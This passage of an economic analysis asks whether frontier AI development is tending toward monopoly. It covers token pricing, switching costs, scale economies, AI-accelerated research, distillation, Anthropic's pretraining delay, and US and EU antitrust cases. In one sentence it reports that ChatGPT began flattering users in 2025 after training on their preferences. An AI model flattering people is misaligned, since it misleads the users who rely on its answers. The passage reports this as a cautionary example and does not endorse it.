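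Anthropic's Fable 5 was a more direct test of how much extra customers would pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* estimated its price at about $10 per million tokens, twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its launch, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's customers stayed with the company but chose a cheaper model. A monopolist could push customers to the expensive model by withdrawing the cheaper ones, but Anthropic would risk losing them to GPT-5.6 Sol.

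Customers' total bills can rise even when tokens get cheaper. If the price per token falls by 80%, a task that uses ten times as many tokens costs twice as much. The OECD says that agents can increase token use by orders of magnitude. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant who says one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. A bill that rises because customers use more tokens is not evidence of monopoly pricing, but it gives them a stronger reason to look for alternatives.

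So far, customers looking for cheaper models mostly look within the leading developers' own product ranges. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all staff, and that standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet were driving the growth in token use. Only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI used platforms for open models.

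### What the leader's margins show

If Anthropic had strong pricing power, it could pass higher costs on to customers. In the third quarter of 2026, its compute costs grew faster than its revenue, but it cut prices and made an operating loss. That counts against monopoly power, although the evidence covers only one quarter, when costs were unusual.

Anthropic's margin on each token is probably much higher than its overall profit margin, because its compute spending also pays for developing new models. If half of the 58 cents it spent on compute per dollar of revenue went to serving customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, serving them cost about 29 cents, leaving 71 cents to cover cloud partners' fees, staff and research. High margins on each sale are normal in an industry that spends heavily before it sells anything, so the trend in margins matters more than their level. Mowshowitz counts Anthropic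 as profitable and notes a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, about 24 cents per dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's fixed compute commitments, which Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also discourage it from raising prices when demand is weak, and would push it towards lower ones. Once Anthropic has paid for a chip, any sale that covers the extra running cost is better than leaving the chip idle.

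Today's low prices may not last, however. PitchBook's July 2026 analyst note, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are paying the difference. If lenders stopped, every developer that depends on them would raise prices, which alone would not show monopoly power. The higher prices would become a monopoly problem if those developers closed and Anthropic kept them.

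### Lock-in that could grow

The amount that a developer can overcharge a locked-in customer depends on the cost of leaving compared with the size of the bill:

largest overcharge = switching cost ÷ (yearly spending × years the customer plans ahead)

Suppose a company pays Anthropic $1 million a year, plans two years ahead and would have to spend $150,000 to switch to a rival. Anthropic could charge it up to 7.5% more than an equally good rival. If the company's spending grew to $5 million a year and the cost of switching stayed the same, the limit would fall to 1.5%.

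Anthropic's largest customers are hard to lock in. The top five paid it roughly $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of 2026, so even a switching cost of $50 million would be about 2% of one such customer's yearly bill. If these customers stay, the more likely reason is that no rival has enough spare chips to serve them.

**Agents tied into a firm's systems.** An agent that handles invoices needs access to the accounting software, permission to make payments, and instructions that staff have tested over months. A firm that switched to a rival's agent would have to set all of this up again. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has to become so embedded in its customers' work that leaving is almost impossible. The OECD says security concerns could raise switching costs as agents get deeper into companies' systems. However, capable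 agents can rewrite instructions and connections for a new supplier, which makes switching easier.

**Access through independent tools.** Some programmers use Claude through another company's coding tool, which lets them change models in its settings. Ramp reported in May that Claude subscriptions no longer cover this use. Subscribers now have to pay separately or use Anthropic's own products, where it is harder to switch to a rival's model.

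**Stored memory.** An assistant that remembers a user's projects, preferences and past conversations becomes more useful over time. A new assistant lacks this knowledge unless the user can export it in a form it can read. Stored memory would help ChatGPT most, since its users return far more often than users of other assistants.

**Bundles with office software.** Google includes Gemini in many Workspace plans, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its office products. Ramp considers these two companies the ones with real lock-in, because changing an office suite is much harder than changing a model. A customer saves nothing by dropping a bundled assistant, so a rival's added value has to cover its full price. If a rival costs $20 a month but is worth only $15 a month more to the customer than Gemini, the customer will keep Gemini.

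The company that controls a phone's operating system can decide which assistant opens by default when the user presses a button. Google controls Android and can favour Gemini there, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade people to install an app. Courts have examined similar defaults in internet search.

Bundles and phone defaults would protect Google and Microsoft more than Anthropic, and could reduce Anthropic's share. Agents are Anthropic's best chance of locking in customers, but those customers have not yet had to choose between an embedded Claude agent and a clearly better rival. OpenAI's newest model is still weak at software engineering, according to SemiAnalysis's GDPx test. If OpenAI took a clear lead in coding for six months and most engineering teams still paid Anthropic the same prices, switching costs would be the most likely explanation.

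## Testing whether a lead reinforces itself

A leader can stay ahead without locking in customers if being ahead today makes it easier to be ahead tomorrow. Economists call this increasing returns. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe four forms that helped digital platforms become dominant: economies of scale, network effects, learning from user data, and customers' inertia. They add a fifth, specific to AI: a better model helps its developer build the next one.

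Inertia comes from switching costs. The other forms need separate tests, because a developer could benefit greatly from one and hardly at all from another.

### Spreading development costs over more sales

Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on a model, and each unit of use costs $1 to serve. One sells 20 billion units and the other 5 billion.

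average cost = development cost ÷ units sold + cost of serving a unit

The larger developer's average cost is $1.50 and the smaller one's is $3. If both charge $2, the larger makes a profit of $10 billion and the smaller loses $5 billion, although their models are equally good.

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve at a lower total cost than two or more. In the example, the two developers together spend $45 billion to supply 25 billion units, while a single developer would spend $35 billion.

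In their law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that training is expensive and each answer is cheap, but argue that a fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

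On those figures, training takes about 8 cents of each dollar of revenue. Menlo's current estimate for the whole industry is that a dollar of model development generates $1.70 of revenue, so development takes about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. The figures differ partly because Menlo's covers all model development, while the $1 billion covers one training run. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore works better for a company that copies last year's model than for one that wants to lead.

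A simple formula gives the number of developers that a market can support:

number of developers = (revenue − cost of serving) ÷ development cost per developer

If customers spend $100 billion, serving them costs $40 billion and each developer spends $20 billion on models, the market supports three developers. If development costs triple while customer spending and serving costs double, it supports two. If customer spending and serving costs instead grow fivefold while development costs triple, it supports five.

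Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has grown about 3.1-fold a year, and say it is unclear whether costs or revenue will grow faster. Revenue has recently grown faster, since Menlo reports that enterprise spending grew 5.4-fold between 2025 and 2026. But if AI spending by Ramp's customers kept growing at October's 1.65% a month, it would rise by only about a fifth in a year. One slow month proves little, but a year of slow growth while training costs kept tripling would be strong evidence that the market is heading for fewer developers.

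Korinek and Vipra see an early sign of this in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired much of the staff of three smaller developers (Inflection, Adept and Character.ai).

### What more users add

Korinek and Vipra expect network effects to matter much less in AI than they did for platforms, because a chatbot, unlike a social network, becomes little or no more useful to each user as others join. Applications inside chatbots could change that. In October 2025, OpenAI began to let companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer services within ChatGPT, according to *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a paper from the European think tank cep. If users choose an assistant for its applications, and companies build applications for the assistant with the most users, ChatGPT would gain a network effect.

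The data feedback loop is a separate mechanism, in which more users produce more conversations, the developer trains on them, the model improves, and more users come. The loop is weaker the faster the returns to additional data fall. If quality rises by one point for each tenfold increase in data, a leader with 100 million conversations is only one point ahead of a rival with 10 million. Korinek and Vipra report a result by the economist Joshua Gans that such learning can even favour the company that is behind, if the returns fall fast enough.

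Goldstein and Salib doubt that ordinary conversations with users do much to improve models. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The scarce input is well-designed problems and practice environments built by engineers. Training too hard on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter people.

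The market evidence supports them. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT has about 4.5 times as many users as Claude, yet Anthropic's best model matches OpenAI's on Epoch's index and is ahead of it in software.

Agents could revive the loop because they leave better records than chats do. A coding agent's log shows whether the tests passed and whether the programmer kept the change. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might matter again for jobs that a model can learn only by practice in the real world, and give the example of an AI that directs an electrician by video. One sign of this would be that the leading developer of agents improves fastest on the kinds of work its customers do most.

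A company that adapts one developer's model to its product also learns where the model fails and how to instruct it, so adapting that developer's next version costs less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally analyzes the consequences of this learning.

Suppose adapting an unfamiliar model costs a customer $100,000, and experience with Claude cuts the cost of adapting the next Claude to $40,000. A rival then has to offer an advantage worth $60,000 to win the customer. If 80% of the experience carries over to the rival's model, the advantage it needs falls to $12,000. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more trouble keeping its customers when their experience carries over to rival models.

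Their model also makes falling prices harder to interpret. When customers learn a lot from using the established developer's product, that developer profits most by charging a low price now, because heavy use builds the experience that will keep customers later. A price cut can therefore result from competition today and still reduce competition later. To check for this, an analyst could time how long several customers' teams take to get a rival's model to the same quality, and repeat the trial a year later. If the time grows while prices fall, the low prices are increasing lock-in.

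### Revenue that buys compute

A leader with more revenue can buy more chips, train a better model and earn still more. This loop works only if the revenue turns into more compute than rivals have and the extra compute produces a clearly better model.

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, but OpenAI's 2026 compute budget averages more per quarter than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Investors make up the difference. A self-reinforcing lead can shut out a rival only if investors stop covering that rival's shortfall.

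Extra compute also improves a model less and less. Goldstein and Salib cite scaling laws, the observed relationship between training compute and model performance, and say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a developer with twice its rival's compute gets a model only about 7% better.

Many buyers choose the best model for a task instead of paying in proportion to quality, so a 7% advantage in quality could win far more than 7% of the sales.

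### Using AI to build better AI

Korinek and Vipra call the last mechanism an intelligence feedback loop. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' makes faster progress on the next version, uses that version to go faster still, and may end up so far ahead that it dominates the market. They say this can happen only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

Developers have started to measure how much research their agents can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates that OpenAI published in November:

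| Research tasks handed to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% completed unaided | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for customers | – | 25% |

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and success on longer tasks rose even faster. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The company still describes people as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

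METR recently judged that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

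Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, the one who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

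Their past forecasts have been both too slow and too fast. In August, even their fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The new forecast relies most on METR's estimate for one company, and that estimate has a wide range.

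#### Why the leader might pull away

For monopoly, the date matters less than whether one developer benefits first. A developer's staff use its newest model before anyone outside can buy it. Suppose the leader and its rival would each gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index without AI's help, but the leader's agents speed up its progress 1.7-fold and the rival's older agents speed up its progress 1.5-fold. The leader then gains 23.8 points in a year and the rival 21, so the gap widens by 2.8 points, or 2.4 months of progress without AI's help. If the wider gap increases the difference between their agents, the gap grows faster the following year.

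Faster progress also turns the same lead in months into a larger lead in points. At 14 points a year, a rival four months behind is 4.7 points behind. If the pace doubles for everyone, a rival still four months behind is 9.3 points behind.

The advantage shrinks if the leader sells its best agents, because rivals can use them for their own research. In METR's evaluation *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models, so the skills they measured are available to every developer. They also found that these skills are becoming harder to measure. To keep the advantage small, Korinek and Vipra suggest a rule that would give outsiders quick access to the leading companies' most capable tools.

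#### Why compute and experiment time might prevent it

An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may then occupy thousands of chips for days. Let p be the share of a project's time that agents can speed up, and s the factor by which they do so:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If experiments take half the time, p is 0.5 and the whole project can never run more than twice as fast, however good the agents are. For an overall speed-up of 1.7, the agents would have to do the other half 5.7 times as fast.

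OpenAI expects something like this. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" and was working towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably be slower than OpenAI's measurements of agents' work suggest. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

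Scarce compute favours the developer with the most chips, which is not necessarily the one with the best model. Even if Anthropic had better models, OpenAI could match it by running more experiments at once. Coding agents also use compute. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up agent bills of $23,000 a day. If a thousand researchers each spent that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $5.75 billion, more than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

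So far this feedback loop has not opened a gap between the leading developers. Agents do much of the work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and their best public models are level on Epoch's index. An analyst would need the same measurement at every frontier developer to see whether one gets more from its agents than the others.

### How rivals catch up

Several things can shrink a lead. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and rivals can copy a finished model, read how its developer built it, or start from a free model.

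**Distillation.** A rival can cheaply buy answers from the leader's model to train its own. Küsters and Kullas report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek refined its models mainly with about 600,000 samples of machine-generated reasoning. At 10,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, buying that many answers from a leading model would cost $60,000.

A rival that uses distillation still needs its own capable model to start from and the chips to train it. The leader can block suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning. The rival also can't distill a model that the leader has not released. Distillation is better for shortening a lead than for reversing one, because a copy trained on a model's answers will seldom be better than the original.

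The size of distillation's effect is uncertain, but withdrawals of models, such as Fable 5 in June, offer a natural test. If open-weight models fall further behind whenever leaders hold models back, and catch up again when access returns, distillation accounts for much of their ability to keep up.

**Published methods.** Korinek and Vipra write that most developers described their methods fairly openly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that competition has since made them secretive. DeepSeek is an exception. In late 2024 it published a paper on its V3 model, which performed far better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4.

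Critics object that DeepSeek's $5 million figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that once DeepSeek had published its work, others could repeat the training run for about the same amount.

Goldstein and Salib also cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching GPT-4, which cost $100 million to train, would have cost about $16 million when DeepSeek's V3 appeared 21 months later, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million to match in two years. They compare this with a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months, where the first company to lay track would not keep its monopoly for long.

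The comparison is imperfect because a cheaper copy of last year's model limits what the leader can charge for last year's quality, but the leader is selling this year's. Customers also do not always choose the cheaper option. Küsters and Kullas cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that buyers gave up $24.8 billion of savings in 2025 by choosing closed models over open ones that were cheaper and at least as good.

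Open-weight models are between three and ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. They stay this close partly because some developers have reasons to give models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models cost it little.

A company's reasons for releasing open models can change. Xu and colleagues note that Meta offered Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, although it had released the weights of its Llama models until 2025. It released an open version later that year. In their model, a developer restricts openness when it has customers worth defending. Companies that are behind are therefore likely to make the most generous open releases, and they may stop if they take the lead.

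### Delay by choice

A leader can also give up part of its lead. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reported the decision in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

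*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. At the usual pace of progress, it equals about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, less than the margin of error when comparing two leading models.

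The AI Futures Project estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, much less than six weeks. That is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped. A delay by one company can still change who has the technology first, even if it hardly changes when the technology arrives.

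Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which directly slows the feedback loop. Rivals took 86 days to match Fable 5 and eight days to match Fable 5.2, so the wait could use up between a sixth and all of such a head start. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the wait can begin before the public release.

A developer that slows down alone loses some of its lead, but the order stays the same if everyone has to slow down. A company that expects its rivals to keep going therefore has a commercial reason to keep its own pauses short. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

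### An illustration: growth against erosion

The following formula puts both sides together. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let G be the lead in months, a the yearly rate at which the lead feeds on itself, and c the yearly rate at which rivals erode it:

lead after one year = G × e^(a − c)

If a − c is −0.4, a lead of 4 months shrinks to 2.7 months after one year and 1.2 months after three. If a − c is +0.5, the same lead grows to 6.6 months after one year and almost 18 months after three.

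A modest difference between developers can be enough for a positive result. For a 4-month lead to grow at a net rate of 0.5 a year, the leader has to add about two months a year at the start. It does this if it progresses at 1.70 times the normal pace and its rival at 1.53 times, after allowing for whatever the rival copies.

Several kinds of data would help to estimate the two rates:

| Rate | What to measure | Evidence so far |
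|---|---|---|
| a | Each developer's pace of progress compared with its own past | About 2 times at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| a | How much faster AI makes each developer's software engineers | The AI Futures Project uses this to forecast automation |
| a | Time between staff's first use of a model and its public release | Developers rarely publish it |
| c | Days that rivals need to match each new leading model | 126 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 86 for Fable 5, at most 50 for GPT-6 Astra |
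| c | Lag of open-weight models on the day of release | No clear trend |
| c | Cost of training a model of fixed quality | Halved every eight months in a 2024 estimate |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) show how to use the second measure. They subtract one from the speed-up, find how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. For an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5. One doubling raises it to 1, which means the engineer works twice as fast.

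From the public record, we can estimate only the difference between a and c. The matching times in the table for GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5, released six months apart, imply that a − c is about −0.8 a year. Using GPT-6 Astra in September instead gives about −1.3. At those rates, a four-month lead shrinks to between one and two months in a year.

These estimates use a few releases from two companies, so they describe how long leads last in general rather than how one company's lead is changing. They also miss any lead a developer has only in unreleased work. The formula can't describe rivals overtaking the leader, which has happened many times, because a lead that shrinks by a constant percentage never reaches zero. Neither rate is likely to stay constant, because a larger lead may help the leader more but also leaves rivals more to copy.

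### Where the economists disagree

Korinek and Vipra are the most worried about tipping, which is when a market with several competitors settles on one or a few. In their account of earlier platforms, a first mover attracts many entrants, everyone loses money for years, and then a shake-out leaves a few survivors that can charge monopoly prices. AI has reached the stage of heavy losses, at least at OpenAI, but no frontier developer has yet left the market. A lead can also disappear quickly. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as far ahead of everything else, but little more than a year later, 16 developers had passed it.

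The OECD cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, along with Korinek and Vipra, for the concern that data loops, self-improving models and preferential access could compound a first mover's advantage. Preferential access is easy to observe. For example, Anthropic let only selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview, so those partners could improve their own products with a model their competitors could not buy. If such arrangements became common and long-lasting, they would spread a leader's advantage into other markets.

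"Contested Ground" takes the opposite view. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarises its argument that generative AI lacks the strong network effects and data loops of search and social media. Each use of a model also costs money in chips and energy, so a dominant company cannot easily give its product away, and entrants can compete on price. In a survey of 323 business leaders in May 2025, most of those who answered were using several models. Three of the article's four authors work at Charles River Associates, a consultancy with a practice in competition cases. Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will repeat the history of social media, but it dates from before the recent gains in automated research. A leader that improves faster than its rivals would not need network effects to stay ahead.

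In March 2024 Küsters and Kullas described AI models as a "winner-takes-most" market. By January 2026 the evidence had changed their minds. They found real competition among several developers, but warned that it could be fragile because the next generation of models would need so much capital. Events since then support both the finding and the warning. First place on Epoch's index has kept changing hands, as it would in a competitive market, but concentration in enterprise spending has risen by almost 1,300 points on Menlo's figures. Küsters and Kullas also note that competition can reverse several times during an investigation that lasts three to five years, and recommend that the European Commission assess these markets every month.

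Goldstein and Salib go furthest, arguing that some market power would be useful. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which suggests that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working, but not so much that they can't profit from success.

In the earlier example, a developer has spent $10 billion on a model, sells 20 billion units a year and can charge more than the $1 serving cost only until rivals match the model. To recover its money, it has to charge $2.50 a unit if its lead lasts four months, but only $1.50 if it lasts a year. Very short leads can therefore mean high prices at launch, or no investment at all.

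In the second case, however, nothing would force the developer to charge as little as $1.50. Goldstein and Salib's defence of market power depends on fast followers arriving within months. It also depends on leaving out automated research, the one mechanism that could make followers slower. Their four arguments concern the competition visible today, falling entry costs, the size of fixed costs, and network effects.

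The disagreement could therefore narrow within a year or two. If automated research speeds up every frontier developer by a similar amount, rivals will keep catching up with the leader, as Goldstein and Salib expect, and the main threat to competition will be the cost of keeping up. If rivals start to need six months to match a new model, and then nine, Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop will be the better explanation, and competition will no longer quickly erode the leader's profits.

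## Comparing with past monopolies and the tests courts use

If rivals stop catching up with the leading AI developer, one of them or the government may ask a court to rule that the leader is a monopolist. The tests courts use are worth knowing even if nobody sues, because lawyers and economists have applied them to real market leaders for more than a century.

### What a US court has to find

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but not to have a monopoly. The Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Grinnell (1966) that a plaintiff has to prove both that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it deliberately gained or kept this power by means other than a better product, business skill or luck.

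A plaintiff can prove monopoly power directly by showing that the company charged more than the competitive price or shut out rivals. Good data on competitive prices are rare, so most plaintiffs instead show that the company has a large market share and that barriers keep rivals from entering or growing. A large share alone is not enough, because rivals may still be able to enter the market and compete.

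Under the rule on conduct, Anthropic could have monopoly power without breaking the law. A court would find no violation if businesses chose Claude because it wrote better software, but might find one if Anthropic had paid cloud companies not to sell rival models. The legality of the conduct matters less for judging whether a monopoly will last, because a lawful monopolist can also charge high prices.

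### How large a share is enough

The most quoted market-share benchmarks come from the Alcoa case, United States v. Aluminum Company of America (1945). Judge Learned Hand wrote that a share of over 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough.

Alcoa's market share depended on which aluminium was counted. The company had over 90% of the market for new aluminium, including the metal it used in its own factories. Adding recycled aluminium to the market reduced the share to about 64%, and also leaving out the metal Alcoa used itself reduced it to about 33%. Judge Learned Hand chose the first method and ruled against Alcoa.

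The same choices about what to count come up in AI. Leaving open-weight models out of Menlo Ventures' market raises Anthropic's share only from 55% to 57%. Counting developers' own use of their models could change the shares much more, because Google runs Gemini inside its search engine and office software.

Some later US courts have set the bar higher than 64%. The law firm Weil (2025) notes that the judge in the Meta case cited many rulings in which shares of 64% to 80% were insufficient. The bar is lower in Europe, where the European Court of Justice held in AKZO v Commission (1991) that a 50% share is itself evidence of a dominant position, except in unusual circumstances. EU law allows a company to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it.

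| Leader and measure | Share | Alcoa benchmarks (US) | AKZO presumption (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, graphics processors, 2023 (OECD) | 90% | About enough | Yes |
| ChatGPT, sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 (Graphite) | 81% | Between doubtful and enough | Yes |
| ChatGPT, visits to AI websites, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 56% | Below doubtful | Yes |
| Anthropic, enterprise API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | Below doubtful | Yes |
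| ChatGPT, users of AI assistants, 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46% | Below doubtful | No |

Anthropic's share would probably not be enough to prove monopoly power in a US court without strong direct evidence of power over prices. Anthropic has also held that share for less than a year. ChatGPT's position depends almost entirely on whether a court counts users, visits or sessions.

### Google's paid defaults

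In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. Google had long held nearly 90% of the US search market, according to NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*.

Google protected this share by paying to be the default search engine. According to the California Lawyers Association, Google had agreements with companies including the browser developers Apple and Mozilla, the wireless carriers Verizon and AT&T, and the phone makers Samsung and Motorola. Google paid its partners $26.3 billion in 2021.

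The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's decision on remedies, explains how the payments kept rivals small for more than a decade. Most people kept the default, so their searches went to Google. Google used the data from those searches to improve its results, and its advertising profits paid for the next round of default payments. Rivals had too few searches to improve at the same rate, and investors had little reason to back them.

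The remedies were milder than the government wanted. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement because a ban would hurt the companies that receive the money. The judgment lasts six years.

#### How the judge treated chatbots

No witness at the liability trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing put it at the centre of the case. Mehta's remedies opinion therefore also aims to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI. The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app, and Google may not forbid its partners from distributing rival chatbots.

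Mehta found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had increased its US searches by 1.5% to 2%. Chatbots also depend on search engines for current information, and Google had turned down OpenAI's request to use its results.

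In the same opinion, Mehta reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024. Google had a similar share of search, yet Mehta called Google a monopolist in search and competition in generative AI fierce. He pointed to new AI entrants such as DeepSeek and Grok, plentiful capital, and models that kept overtaking each other. Nobody had taken market share from Google in search, and no new competitor had entered.

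Much of the evidence on AI came from executives at Google and OpenAI and from Google's economist, who had reason to describe the market as competitive. Mehta was also not deciding whether OpenAI had a monopoly. But later data support the finding. ChatGPT's share of web visits has fallen by about 31 percentage points since OpenAI made its estimate.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google's payments to be the default search engine. The states argue that otherwise Google can use the profits from its illegal conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that it won by competing on the merits and that the law never forbids this (MediaPost's *Google Pushes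 Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, more than six years after the government sued.

### Meta's lost monopoly

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that the company had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

In its case against Meta, the FTC defined a market called personal social networking, which contained only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* says that separating social networking from social media might once have made sense, but that the wall between them "has since broken down". Judge Boasberg therefore added TikTok and YouTube to the market. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp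 Deals* reports that Meta's share of this larger market was below 50% by time spent, and that adding TikTok alone would have been enough to defeat the FTC.

The date at which the court assessed whether Meta had monopoly power also mattered. The FTC had sued under a provision that lets it stop conduct that breaks the law now or is about to. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the FTC therefore had to prove that Meta still had monopoly power, regardless of its past power. The FTC has appealed, and an antitrust professor told Bloomberg that it could challenge the choice of date.

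According to Meta's lawyers at Kellogg Hansen (2025), the evidence that persuaded Judge Boasberg included field experiments, outages of Meta's apps, and India's ban on TikTok. When one app disappeared, users spent more time on the others, so the apps were substitutes.

Analysts can use the same method for AI. Suppose Claude is down for a day when its customers would have used 100 million tokens. If they use an extra 45 million OpenAI tokens and an extra 10 million tokens from open-weight models, 45% of the lost use has moved to OpenAI and 10% to open-weight models. A short outage understates long-run switching because many customers wait. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted longer, and usage data from that period could show whether customers moved to an older Claude model or to a rival.

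The ruling is a reason to doubt that a dominant AI company will stay dominant. Meta lost any hold it had on the market without a court breaking it up, because new kinds of apps attracted its users. It earned large profits for years in the meantime.

### The claim that chatbots are a market

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas. Apple had made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system, and the plaintiffs called this an illegal arrangement to shut out rivals such as xAI's Grok. The complaint by xAI (2025) alleged that OpenAI had at least 80% of a market for generative AI chatbots and that Grok had only a few percent. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* notes that the plaintiffs must also prove that reduced competition, not just ordinary rivalry, harmed them. Apple and OpenAI say their arrangement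 was never exclusive.

The rulings so far have not settled whether chatbots are a separate market:

- **November 2025.** Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case, but said that this was not a judgment on the merits, according to Reuters' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025).
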